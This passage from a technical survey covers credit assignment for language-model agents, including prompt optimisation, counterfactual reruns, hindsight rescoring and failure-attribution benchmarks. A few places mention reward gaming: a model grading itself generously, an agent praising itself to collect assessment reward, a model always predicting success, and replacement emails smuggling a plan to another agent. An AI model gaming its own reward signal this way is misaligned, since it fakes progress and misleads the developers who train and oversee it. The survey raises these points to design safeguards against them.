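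SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA followed a single accepted edit that encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". Fuller answers probably matched a few of the selection tasks, but they were too long on the test.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for SkillOpt's result with Qwen. The skill file's score on the selection tasks rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, and the final version scored about the same on the test, at 78.9%. But the one-line prompt scored 82.2% on the test, which makes the starting score of 62.0% look oddly low. SkillOpt may have started with a poor skill file or under different testing conditions, and then only partly made up for it.

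The gains on MATH-500 were real, but DeepSeek's did not come from better mathematics. GEPA's prompt corrected 18 of its answers and made 4 correct ones wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had run out of tokens before answering. In the other six, it had found the right value but written it in a form the scoring program didn't accept, such as 106 instead of 106°. The prompt included an instruction to give only the final answer and a description of the accepted formats. These failures are unusually easy to attribute, because the cause is visible in the output and one sentence in the prompt can fix it.

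Giummarra and colleagues didn't do the same audit for Qwen, but they ran the whole process for it twice. In the earlier run, which had many timeouts, GEPA raised the score from 80.4% to 85.2%. All these tasks take a single turn, so the replication is only indirect evidence about agents that act over many turns.

### More validation tasks or more rewrites

A misleading validation score doesn't always lead to a worse prompt. Hu and Tang gave GEPA the same total budget with either 16 or 256 validation tasks, on a test of sorting questions into categories. The validation score overstated the gain by 26.5 points with 16 tasks, but didn't overstate it with 256. The real gains were almost identical, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Scores from the smaller set were noisier, but scoring each candidate used less of the budget, so GEPA could build up 91 candidates instead of 9.

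This worked because the starting prompt was poor and easy to improve. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from a strong prompt with 16 validation tasks, the reported gain was 25.0 points, but the real gain was 1.6.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, use even less validation. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts using only the small-batch test, then scores 20 of them on the full validation set. They tried choosing the 20 at random and with a trained predictor, and neither was consistently better. At least one of the two versions beat GEPA in seven of ten comparisons, even though GEPA fully validated 30 prompts. But this count overstates the advantage, because having two versions gave the method two chances to win each comparison.

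Stricter acceptance rules didn't help in Hu and Tang's experiments. In a simpler loop, where a model rewrote its own instructions, they kept a rewrite only if its improvement was statistically significant. On the question-sorting test, this lowered the score by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, compared with keeping any rewrite that scored higher. The rule blocked too many real improvements along with the false ones.

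Hu and Tang recommend measuring the final gain on tasks that the optimizer has never used. Running the first and last prompts on 64 such tasks removed the average bias, though a typical estimate was still off by 5.7 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks, which requires little compute if the tasks are short questions. For software repairs that use 131,000 tokens per attempt, even the 64-task check would take about 17 million tokens, and random variation within each long attempt would add more noise.

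## Credit from rerunning the attempt with one thing changed

A score test on a rewritten prompt shows whether the whole rewrite helped, but it can't isolate the effect of one action in an earlier attempt. To test a single action, a program has to restore the state just before it and rerun the attempt from there. In the corridor, the program would go back to just before action 1, make the agent take the key and let it continue. If the door opens in this rerun but stays shut in another where the agent walks past the key again, the missing key caused the failure.

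Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs an experiment like this, or a method checked against such experiments. Someone who only reads finished transcripts can't tell a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. The paper mentions MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 transcripts. Poor verification is a common type, but it also appears often in successful attempts.

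### Credit as a difference between two reruns

Zhang defines credit in the same way. Let z be everything that affects the rest of the attempt just before an action, including facts the agent can't see. If the agent took action a and could have taken a′ instead, the credit for a is

Δ = E[R | z, a] − E[R | z, a′]

Both averages use the same later behaviour, step limit and scoring. In the corridor, comparing "take the key" with "walk past it" gives 1 − 0 = 1. Comparing "take the key" with the agent's usual behaviour gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the advantage. The result also depends on the agent's later behaviour. If someone warns the agent before the rerun that its last attempt failed, it may act more carefully afterwards, and the result would then no longer describe the original agent.

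Zhang proves that comparing reruns from a restored state gives an unbiased estimate of Δ. The program restores state z and continues with a, then restores z again and continues with a′, and subtracts the second score from the first. A single difference can be far from Δ by chance, but the average converges to Δ as the number of pairs grows.

Without reruns, a transcript may not even show whether an action helped or hurt, as in the earlier hidden-coin example. The table gives the arithmetic for that example. The fair coin Z is 1 or 0, the agent's action A always equals Z, and the observed reward is always 1. The table fills in the unobserved rewards in two different ways.

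| World | Coin | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 (observed) | 0 | +1 |
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 (observed) | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 (observed) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 (observed) | −1 |

The difference averages +½ in the first world and −½ in the second. A single rerun can distinguish the two worlds. If we restore an attempt in which the coin landed on 1 and force action 0, the rerun earns 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

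### Sampling new endings from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used reruns to train models on maths problems. When a model solves a problem without tools, the state is simply the text so far, so a program can restore it by giving the model the question and the partial solution again. VinePPO has the model write K new endings from the start of each reasoning step, normally nine. The share that reach the right answer estimates the value of that state:

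V̂(s_t) = (1/K) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)

The credit for a step is V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t). If three of nine endings succeed from the state before a step and eight of nine succeed from the state after it, every token in that step gets a credit of 5/9, or about 0.56. The extra endings serve only to estimate values, and the rest of the training is ordinary PPO.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared these estimates with those of PPO's critic. They sampled 256 endings from each state, treated their average reward as the true value, and tested how often each method picked the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO usually picked the best step, while the critic was close to chance for most of training, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the variation in final rewards.

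Generating the extra endings made each training iteration take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so the gain must come from better credit assignment.

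Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so VinePPO generates most of its extra endings to evaluate steps that make little difference.

### Restarting where the model thinks it went wrong

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) restarts from a single point in a failed solution and compares two ways of choosing that point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model that wrote the solution to identify the first wrong step, and restarts just before it. The model then writes four new endings. The program compares these with one another, as in GRPO, and training changes only the probabilities of the new text. The rest of the batch is four complete solutions to the same problem. Another method, R3L, also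 retries from a chosen step.

In the corridor, restarting after a failure is useful only from the point before action 1. A random choice among the ten restart points picks that one a tenth of the time. From any later point, all four endings fail and get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them.

Samanta and colleagues analysed this advantage for an idealised algorithm. Let p be the share of visited states in which some action would be better than the agent's usual behaviour by at least a set margin. If the algorithm can recognise these states, it needs fewer samples by a factor of 1/p², and the guaranteed improvement from each update grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. In the corridor p is 0.1, so the algorithm would need a hundredth of the samples. These guarantees assume a perfect judge of where to restart, and SRPO's judge is far from perfect.

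On coding problems, Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's restart points with the step that Claude Opus 4.5 judged to be the first error. About half of the restarts came at or before that step, which removes the mistake but wastes some good work if the restart is too early. At least one of the four new endings succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error and so kept the mistake.

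SRPO still learned two to three times faster than GRPO on these problems, while RRPO learned at about the same speed as GRPO. Restarting therefore seems to help only if the model chooses the restart point reasonably well. But Samanta and colleagues trained and tested on the same 383 problems, holding back only some of the automatic checks, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to new problems.

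The evidence from other subjects is harder to interpret. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on 400 olympiad maths problems, SRPO gave the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. But the model scored 25.5% on olympiad problems, no better than the 26.0% it scored before training, while its score on physics questions rose from 26.6% to 45.5%. Since the maths training raised the physics score but not the olympiad score, it may have changed how the model presents its answers more than how it reasons. Samanta and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

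### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a debugging tool for systems in which one agent plans and instructs the others. GPT-4o reads the record of a failed attempt, splits it wherever the planner made a new plan, and identifies a possible mistake in each part. It then rewrites the plan or instruction where the mistake may have occurred. The tool restores a checkpoint and reruns the system from there three times with the rewritten text.

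GPT-4o attributed one failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened the file, so telling it to open the file again changed nothing and the attempt still failed. DoVer counted this diagnosis as refuted. In another case, the new instruction was to jump to the end of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time, so the attempt failed without testing the diagnosis. Between 29% and 67% of DoVer's tests were inconclusive in this way, depending on the dataset. After the researchers gave the browsing agent a way to jump to the end of a page and improved its handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three of the cases that had been inconclusive.

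DoVer's reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two hard sets of web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems. On one of the hard sets, two methods that criticised the attempt only after it had ended repaired none of the 26 failures. This comparison is biased towards DoVer because it had about 12 reruns for each failure it tried to repair. Different edits could repair the same failure, so an attempt need not have a single decisive step.

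*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the rerun to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspected step, adds a correction that fits the diagnosis and reruns the attempt. If the failed attempt now succeeds, the method uses that as evidence when it makes its final choice of step. Lin and colleagues report that, on four benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model, with the largest gains on tool use.

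### A control that changes nothing

An agent that fails a task may succeed on a second try without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how often this happens in 62 failures from a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed attempt and proposes a replacement for one action. The program then runs the original agent five times from the state before that action, starting each run with the replacement. It does the same with the agent's original action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

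When the program replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. DoVer had no such control, so we don't know how many of its repaired failures would have succeeded without the repair. The 27.7% can't be subtracted from DoVer's results because the tasks and agents were different.

In one example, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the attempt failed because the agent's email was missing or incomplete. Eleven of the 13 models proposed changes that raised the success rate by at least 60 percentage points. Most of these rewrote the email at step 43, but two had the agent look up an order at step 34. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five runs failed. Three of the five control runs, which kept the original refund, succeeded, so the change scored −60 points. Without the control runs, a change at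 step 42 could have been credited with the 60% success rate that came from simply restarting there.

The best model, Grok 4.7, succeeded 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points above its control, so almost all of its repairs were real. Canale and Soulis also removed or shortened free text in the replacement actions, because a model could otherwise use an email's wording to pass the agent a new plan.

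A control matters more when several corrections are tried. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. If a restarted agent succeeds one time in five regardless of the correction, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five useless corrections will appear to work.

### When rerunning one step also reruns the next

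*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the agent choose again at one step, without suggesting a better action, and compares the new outcomes with the original failure. This can make harmless early steps appear to have caused the failure. Suppose the agent whistles or stays silent before it decides whether to take the key. Restarting from the whistle also gives it another chance to take the key, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 50%, just as it does when restarting from the decision about the key.

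Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which a new choice still clearly changes the outcome. In the corridor, that is the step at the key, since every rerun from a later point fails. Canale and Soulis's control leads to the same conclusion in another way. If the program replays the original whistle and lets the agent continue, half of those runs also succeed, so the whistle gets no credit.

Two steps can also cause a failure together. In a test Shah built, an attempt fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. If the program keeps one mistake and reruns the other step, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Each mistake then seems responsible for 0.7 of the failure, or 1.4 in total. But rerunning both steps lowers the failure rate to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they account for only 0.91.

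The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages the effect of each mistake over the order in which the program puts the mistakes back. Added first, a mistake raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and added second, from 0.3 to 1. The average is

½ × (0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455

Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. This shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah tested it only on small artificial models. The number of combinations doubles with each added step, so longer attempts require sampling.

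### What a snapshot can miss

The guarantee for reruns depends on restoring everything that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in simulated tasks where tool calls failed at random. A fixed script continued each task, so no language model added variation. The restored snapshots had the same hash (a digital fingerprint of the saved data) as the originals. Even so, the restored run differed from the live one in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

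The snapshots had left out the current position in the random-number stream that decided which calls failed. Once the program restored that position as well, all 24 runs matched at both failure rates. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each snapshot matched every time.

How much this fault matters depends on the claim. The average credit can still be correct, because the runs differed about as often as runs with independent randomness would, and Zhang's result allows the randomness to differ between reruns. But finding out whether one particular attempt would have succeeded with the same randomness and one action changed requires an exact replay. A subtler problem is that if every copy starts with the same random numbers, five reruns repeat the same tool failures, so their average is little evidence of what would happen with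 other random numbers. In this test the final grade never changed, because the script kept retrying failed calls.

Even an attempt that is only text can be hard to restore exactly. VinePPO gives the model its partial solution again, but reading the text back in can produce slightly different internal numbers than writing it did. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compared this shortcut with resuming from the model's saved internal state. The two methods gave different credit estimates for a token in 33.8% of 636 cases, while two exact resumptions differed in 15.1%. Reversals between helpful and harmful were much rarer, at 3.9% and 1.1% respectively. The disagreement disappeared in a smaller test with software whose calculations don't depend on how it groups the text. In training that averages these estimates, the shortcut probably adds noise more than systematic error.

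Tool-using agents can be even less repeatable. In *Before the Fall*, 7 of 25 natural failures gave unstable results when replayed, as did 23 of 50 attempts with mild faults added on purpose. Many benchmarks for failure attribution also get their known errors by adding faults on purpose.

### The price of a rerun

Rerunning a long attempt from every turn uses many tokens. For a 64-turn software repair, nine reruns from each turn would make 576 partial reruns. If each covers half the attempt on average, together they use 288 times as many tokens as the attempt itself, or about 38 million. Testing only one suspected turn uses far fewer tokens, but detecting a small effect still takes many runs. A developer needs about 200 reruns with each action for the difference between success rates of 60% and 50% to equal two standard errors.

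Some actions can't be undone. A program can restore a simulated shop after a refund, but it can't take back a real payment or an email that a customer has read. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitations that give reproducible results. Developers can test many agents with such imitations, though they may not behave like the real services. Adding checkpoints can also take considerable engineering, as Ma and colleagues found with two existing agent systems.

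Canale and Soulis also tested a supervising model that saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one of these actions. On the failing attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 30.6 points as a live supervisor, and by 45.2 points when it read the whole record afterwards, knowing that the attempt had failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost equally well both ways.

### Training without a causal claim

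An explanation of why an attempt succeeded or failed needs to be tested by rerunning the attempt with one thing changed, but a training signal can be useful without explaining the outcome. GRPO assigns the wrong credit to nine of the ten actions in the corridor, yet the agent still learns to take the key. SRPO sped up learning even though about half of its restarts probably came too late.

Zhang accepts critics, model judges and imagined counterfactuals as sources of training signals, but insists that "the claim must not exceed the evidence". By this standard, even VinePPO's estimates don't automatically measure causal effects, because giving the model its text again may not restore its exact state. A developer can test a training signal by comparing the scores of agents trained with and without it on the same budget. That test can justify using the signal, but it doesn't verify the blame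 assigned to any particular step. A developer who wants to turn that blame into a permanent rule, such as "check every order before sending the email", has more reason to rerun the attempt.

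## Reflections used to train the model's weights

A rule in an agent's prompt works only while it stays there. Several methods from 2026 instead use reflection only during training. A model's reflection suggests which actions deserve credit or what to try next, the environment scores the result, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. If this works, the agent keeps the improvement after the reflection is removed.

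Suppose the corridor agent takes the key in only one attempt in a hundred. Then 92% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain no success to learn from. With "take the key first" in the prompt, most attempts succeed. Training on those successes with the advice deleted from the prompt makes the agent more likely to take the key without being told. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, experiential reinforcement learning. After a first attempt, the agent rewrites its system prompt and tries again. Training uses both attempts, and also teaches the model to reproduce a successful retry from the original prompt.

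An agent trained this way may improve because the reflection assigns credit more accurately, or because its advice produces successes that ordinary sampling would have missed. Headline results rarely separate these two effects, so ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, are important.

### Retrying from the diagnosed step

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, restart an attempt where the model thinks it went wrong, as SRPO does, but also give the model written advice for the retry. For each task:

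1. The agent makes four ordinary attempts.
2. The same model reads each attempt and writes a diagnosis with a root cause, a suggestion and the turn where the problem first appeared.
3. Unless the model judges the attempt fully successful, the program restarts from that turn with the advice in the prompt.
4. The program joins the original opening to the new ending and deletes the advice.
5. Training compares the originals and retries as in GRPO, but gives no gradient to the turns before the restart.

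An original attempt and its retry have the same opening, so the opening can't explain a difference between their scores. If every turn adds equal noise, leaving out the first six of ten turns removes 60% of the variance. It also discards some information, since other attempts in the group may show whether the opening was good.

R3L also gives successes more weight, because most attempts at hard tasks fail and the model would otherwise learn mainly what to avoid. It sets the advantage of the highest-reward attempts in each group to 3, triples any other positive advantage, and leaves negative ones unchanged.

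In one example, an agent had to put a keychain in a dresser. For 25 steps it revisited the same places and never checked the armchair where the keychain was. The reflection described the error as a lack of systematic search, and the agent restarted from the beginning. On the retry, it found the keychain on step 4 and finished in eight steps.

If the diagnosis places the mistake too late, the retry repeats it, as with SRPO. Training also excludes the real mistake in that pair, because it is part of the opening. If another attempt in the group succeeded, the failed retry gets a negative advantage, which limits the damage. If none succeeded, the highest reward in the group is zero, and the published rule would give every failure an advantage of 3 unless the program skips such groups.

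Shi and colleagues also train the model to write diagnoses, using only those whose retry scored higher than the original attempt. A wrong diagnosis can pass this filter if the retry succeeds by luck. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model's diagnosis was within one step of a reference label in 76% of the ALFWorld failures they checked. Retries from those steps succeeded 85% of the time, but retries from wrong steps succeeded 43% of the time. By these figures, about one in seven successful retries started from the wrong step. Shi and colleagues conclude that accurate diagnosis causes the higher success rate. But failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair, and the comparison has no control that restarts at the same step without advice.

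### Where R3L's gain comes from

Shi and colleagues report relative gains of 5% to 52% for R3L. This range matches their comparisons with GRPO on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the 7-billion-parameter model, R3L scores 0.948 on ALFWorld, only 1.6% above GRPO's 0.933. With Llama-3.2-3B, R3L scores 0.495, which is below GRPO's 0.521.

The 52% gain is on GSM8K. Shi and colleagues note that a model's score after training can be lower than its published score on such tests, partly because the required answer format is different. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting.

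They also removed parts of R3L from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The figures are average rewards.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Opening included in training | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.706 |
| No extra weight on successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.685 |
| No reflection or retries | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.474 |

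R3L refines credit by leaving out the opening, but this adds only about 1.5 points. That gain is small compared with the variation between experiments. R3L scores 0.385 on ScienceWorld in one table and 0.482 in another, for what appears to be the same setting.

Retries matter more, especially on GSM8K. On ALFWorld, however, R3L without reflection keeps 84% of the full method's lead over GRPO. In a separate test, GRPO with extra weight on successes scored 0.807, which would be only 42% of that lead. These two versions should be similar, except that R3L also drops two of GRPO's usual limits on how far training can move the model. Much of the ALFWorld gain therefore seems to come from changes unrelated to reflection.

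R3L saves computation on long attempts because a retry doesn't repeat the opening. On ALFWorld, the smallest model took about 75 turns per training sample with R3L, compared with 114 with GRPO. Repeatedly retrying the same attempt didn't help. With the total number of attempts fixed, one retry per original attempt scored 0.928, and four in a row scored 0.896.

### Learning to recover from a mistake

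*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) restarts the agent after its mistake so that it learns to recover. The method merges attempts with identical openings into a tree that branches where the attempts first differ. At a branch where scores differ, a stronger model compares the worst attempt with another that did at least as well and writes a hint. *ReflectPO* then restores the environment to its state after the weaker stretch of actions, inserts the hint and lets the agent continue. It also inserts hints where an agent has repeated its actions in a loop. As in R3L, training deletes the hint and ignores the opening.

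For an original action a at branch v, the credit is

A(v, a) = (average reward of attempts that took a at v) − (average reward of all attempts through v)

For every action in a recovery, it is

A = (reward of the recovery) − (reward of the original attempt)

The program divides both by a common standard deviation and limits each result to between −1 and 1. In the corridor, if four of eight attempts take the key, taking it gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 before this scaling, which is its true advantage. If the agents with the key then differ only in whether they whistle, whistling gets 1 − 1 = 0. But an action where no attempts diverge gets the same credit as the most recent branch. If all the agents walk silently to the door, every action after taking the key in a successful attempt also gets 0.5.

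A bad hint usually does little more than waste a rerun. With pass-or-fail scores, the original attempt at such a branch scored 0, so a rerun that also fails earns no credit and no penalty. But if the rerun succeeds by luck, everything the agent did after the restart earns credit.

Li and Cai tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on BFCL-v3, which tests function calling over several turns, and τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers. Their ablation separates the effects of credit assignment and exploration more clearly than R3L's. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B. Reinforce++ is a standard training method based on outcome rewards.

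| Version | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.75 | 33.55 | 39.64 |
| Reinforce++ | 43.50 | 35.05 | 41.32 |
| Reinforce++ with tree credit | 46.88 | 32.73 | 43.23 |
| Full ReflectPO | 48.13 | 37.41 | 45.36 |

Tree credit added 1.9 points overall, and recovery attempts added another 2.1. But tree credit alone lowered the τ²-Bench score, perhaps because simulated customers word their replies differently each time, so few attempts share a long enough history to compare. GiGPO had the best overall score among the other methods, 42.8. Unlike ReflectPO, it had no hints from a stronger model, so part of ReflectPO's lead may come from those hints.

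The trained agent can sometimes recover without a hint. In one task, it converted a budget of 20,000 yuan to $2,857.14 but set the limit to 20,000, then corrected it. Such recoveries are uncommon. In a judge model's assessment, the untrained Qwen3-8B corrected about 19% of its wrong steps, and training with ReflectPO gave a rate only about 2.5 points higher than training with Reinforce++.

### Dividing one score among several skills

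RLDS, the method that Terzolo and colleagues propose, builds on R3L's retries. The developer lists the skills a task needs, and the model grades its own attempt on each from 1 to 5 and names the turn that decided it. If attempt i scores R_i and gets grade g_{i,k} for skill k, that skill's share of the score is

r_{i,k} = R_i × (g_{i,k} − 1) / Σ_j (g_{i,j} − 1)

For example, two attempts at a science experiment both score 0.4, so GRPO would give them the same credit. In the first, the agent doesn't collect the equipment but reasons well. In the second, it collects everything but misreads the result. If each attempt gets a 5 for its strength and a 1 for its weakness, the second attempt's shares are 0.4 for collecting and 0 for reasoning. The average share for each skill is 0.2, so the second attempt's credit is +0.2 for collecting and −0.2 for reasoning. RLDS then concentrates each skill's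 credit around the turn that decided it.

The shares of credit always add up to the real score, so a model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously. Wrong grades only move credit between skills. But if an attempt scores zero, there is no credit to divide, and the diagnosis affects only which turns get the blame.

With Qwen3-4B, RLDS scored 11.5 points above GRPO on ScienceWorld and 9.8 points above on FrozenLake, a grid with hidden hazards. It made no clear difference on HotpotQA or on writing research reports, where the skills within an attempt varied less. The gains are over plain GRPO, so they include the effect of the retries. The margins of error, about two or three points, don't cover variation between training runs. Each training step took 2.4 times as long as GRPO's on FrozenLake but 11% less time on ScienceWorld, where restarting partway through saved more time.

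Terzolo and colleagues recommend that developers choose skills that follow the stages of a task, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. When the skills were general, such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to name the same turn for all of them.

### Rescoring actions once the outcome is known

Retries change which attempts the agent learns from. HCAPO and RELACE, which both adapt the original hindsight credit assignment method, use only ordinary attempts and change how credit is assigned. They are therefore a better test of whether a model's hindsight improves credit assignment.

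In HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduce, the program adds the attempt's final state to the prompt. It then calculates how probable the model finds each action it took. Call this p^H_t for action t. The model writes nothing new, so this step takes only about 8% of training time. The action's weight is

ρ_t = p^H_t / (average p^H over the attempt)

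limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. The program multiplies the discounted final reward by this weight, compares the results across the group and adds them to the GRPO score.

HCAPO divides each action's hindsight probability by the average for the attempt, but the theory requires dividing by the action's probability without hindsight. As a result, HCAPO can reward actions for being obvious. Suppose that, given that the door opened, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to taking the key and 0.99 to each other action, because there was little else to do at those steps. Taking the key then gets a weight of 0.96 and the other actions get just over 1, so the only action that mattered gets the least credit.

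Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, point out this gap and calculate the probability both with and without the outcome:

u_t = p^H_t / p_t

Taking the key had a probability of 0.5 before the outcome was known, so its ratio is 1.9. The ratio for every other action is about 1. Dividing each ratio by the average of 1.09 gives 1.74 for taking the key and 0.92 for the others. The program then reduces the 1.74 to 1.2. RELACE compares the weighted rewards of actions taken in matching states, as GiGPO does. *Retrospective In-Context Learning* makes a similar before-and-after comparison using written feedback instead of the outcome.

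Neither calculation can identify the mistake in a failed attempt that scores zero, because any weight times zero is zero. In the corridor, RELACE still penalises walking past the key, but only because other attempts from the same state succeeded.

The limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep the model's hindsight, when it is wrong, from changing a reward by more than 20%. Both methods also discard negative corrections in successful attempts and keep the ordinary GRPO score. The 20% limit protects less in HCAPO when all attempts in a group succeed, because the rewards then differ little and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences.

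Tan and colleagues found a consistent error in the model's judgement. It easily recognised the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to finding the object or opening a container. They therefore averaged each action's credit with that of the next action. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the smaller model's score rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%. The averaging passes credit back only one step, so it can't carry credit from the door back to the key.

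Tan and colleagues also varied the weight of the hindsight credit relative to the GRPO score. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ALFWorld success rate rose from 79.7% at a weight of 0.2 to 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1. This is fairly good evidence that the hindsight credit helps, since the model had no guided retries. HCAPO also shortened shopping attempts from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

The most useful comparison for RELACE is between versions with and without the ordinary probability p_t, which had WebShop success rates of 79.4% and 75.8%. Comparing RELACE with GiGPO, which scored 73.8%, is less useful because GiGPO's figure comes from another paper and RELACE discounted delayed rewards much more heavily, which favours shorter successful attempts. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights measure "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". For instance, knowing that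 an attempt ended at the dining table makes any step towards the table look more likely, whether or not it was needed.

### Rewarding partial progress

When every attempt in a group fails, rescoring doesn't help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, address this by having the agent estimate how much of the task it completed, as a number φ between 0 and 1. The attempt earns an extra reward of

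max(φ − Φ, 0)

where Φ is the best average success rate that any earlier group reached on the same task. Suppose a shopping agent finds the right product but buys the wrong size, and φ is 0.6. If the best earlier group succeeded 25% of the time, the attempt earns 0.35. Once a group has succeeded 75% of the time, the same attempt earns nothing extra.

RetroAgent gives this reward equally to every step, so the reward separates promising failures from hopeless ones but doesn't show which action was responsible. It helps mainly with exploration.

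The agent also writes a lesson after each attempt. For a new attempt, the program may retrieve one of these lessons. It favors lessons that came from similar tasks and have helped before, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. Training mixes attempts with and without a lesson so that the agent doesn't depend on having one.

The rising threshold Φ limits the damage when the agent overestimates its progress, but only on tasks it can sometimes solve. On a task it never solves, Φ stays at zero, so an attempt that only looks good keeps earning a reward. One version of RetroAgent reduces such errors by giving the model the true outcome and a contrasting attempt. Another trains the model to predict whether it succeeded and gives it the task's reward when the prediction is correct. If failures score zero, correctly predicting a failure also earns zero, so a model that always predicts success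 would earn the same reward.

With Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues report gains over GRPO of 18.3% on ALFWorld, 15.4% on WebShop, 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9% on Minesweeper. These comparisons test the progress reward and the stored lessons together, so they don't show which one helped.

A related method, from *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does separate the effect of writing an assessment from the effect of rewarding it. The agent assesses its progress before every action. During part of training, a positive assessment adds 0.1 to its reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. An agent that praised itself for 30 turns would gain 3, three times the usual reward for success. The assessment reward therefore starts at zero, reaches full strength between training steps 50 and 70, and returns to zero by step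 80.

With Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, GRPO alone scored 86.7%. Having the agent write assessments raised the score to 91.4%, and also rewarding the assessments raised it to 96.9%. The corresponding scores on WebShop were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so most of the gain there came from writing the assessments. The agent still writes them after training, so some of the benefit may depend on the extra text.

### Small models and borrowed baselines

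The models trained in these experiments have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the environments are small simulations with automatic scoring. An ALFWorld attempt typically stops after 50 actions and a WebShop attempt after 15. Software repairs often take more actions, and their environments are much harder to restore and compare.

Training can make a small model very good at one environment. Chakrabarti and Indurthi report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.0% and 25.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no training on these tasks. Much of what the small model learned is probably specific to these two simulations, such as how the shop's search engine works. It is unclear how much a model that already writes good plans would gain from the same training.

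Comparisons between these methods are also less reliable than they look, because several papers copy their baselines from earlier work. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, Tan and colleagues list a GRPO success rate of 56.8%, well below HCAPO's 68.5%. Chakrabarti and Indurthi take their GRPO figure from a different paper, which reports 71.4% for the same model, about three points above HCAPO.

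## Can a model reading a transcript find the step that caused the failure?

Reflexion, GEPA and R3L depend on a model that reads a failed attempt and identifies what went wrong. If the model picks the wrong step, its advice will often be wrong too. Since 2025, researchers have tested this ability directly by giving a model, called the judge, the transcript of a failed attempt and comparing the step it picks with a reference label.

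### The Who&When benchmark

The best-known test, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains transcripts of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents. A program assembled the team for 126 of them, and these transcripts average 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and average 29 steps.

Expert annotators read each transcript and named one responsible agent and one decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They discussed cases they were unsure about until they agreed. Testing a label would mean correcting the step and rerunning the task, but the annotators only read the transcripts, so the labels are human judgements that no experiment has confirmed.

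The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole transcript and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers the decisive error.
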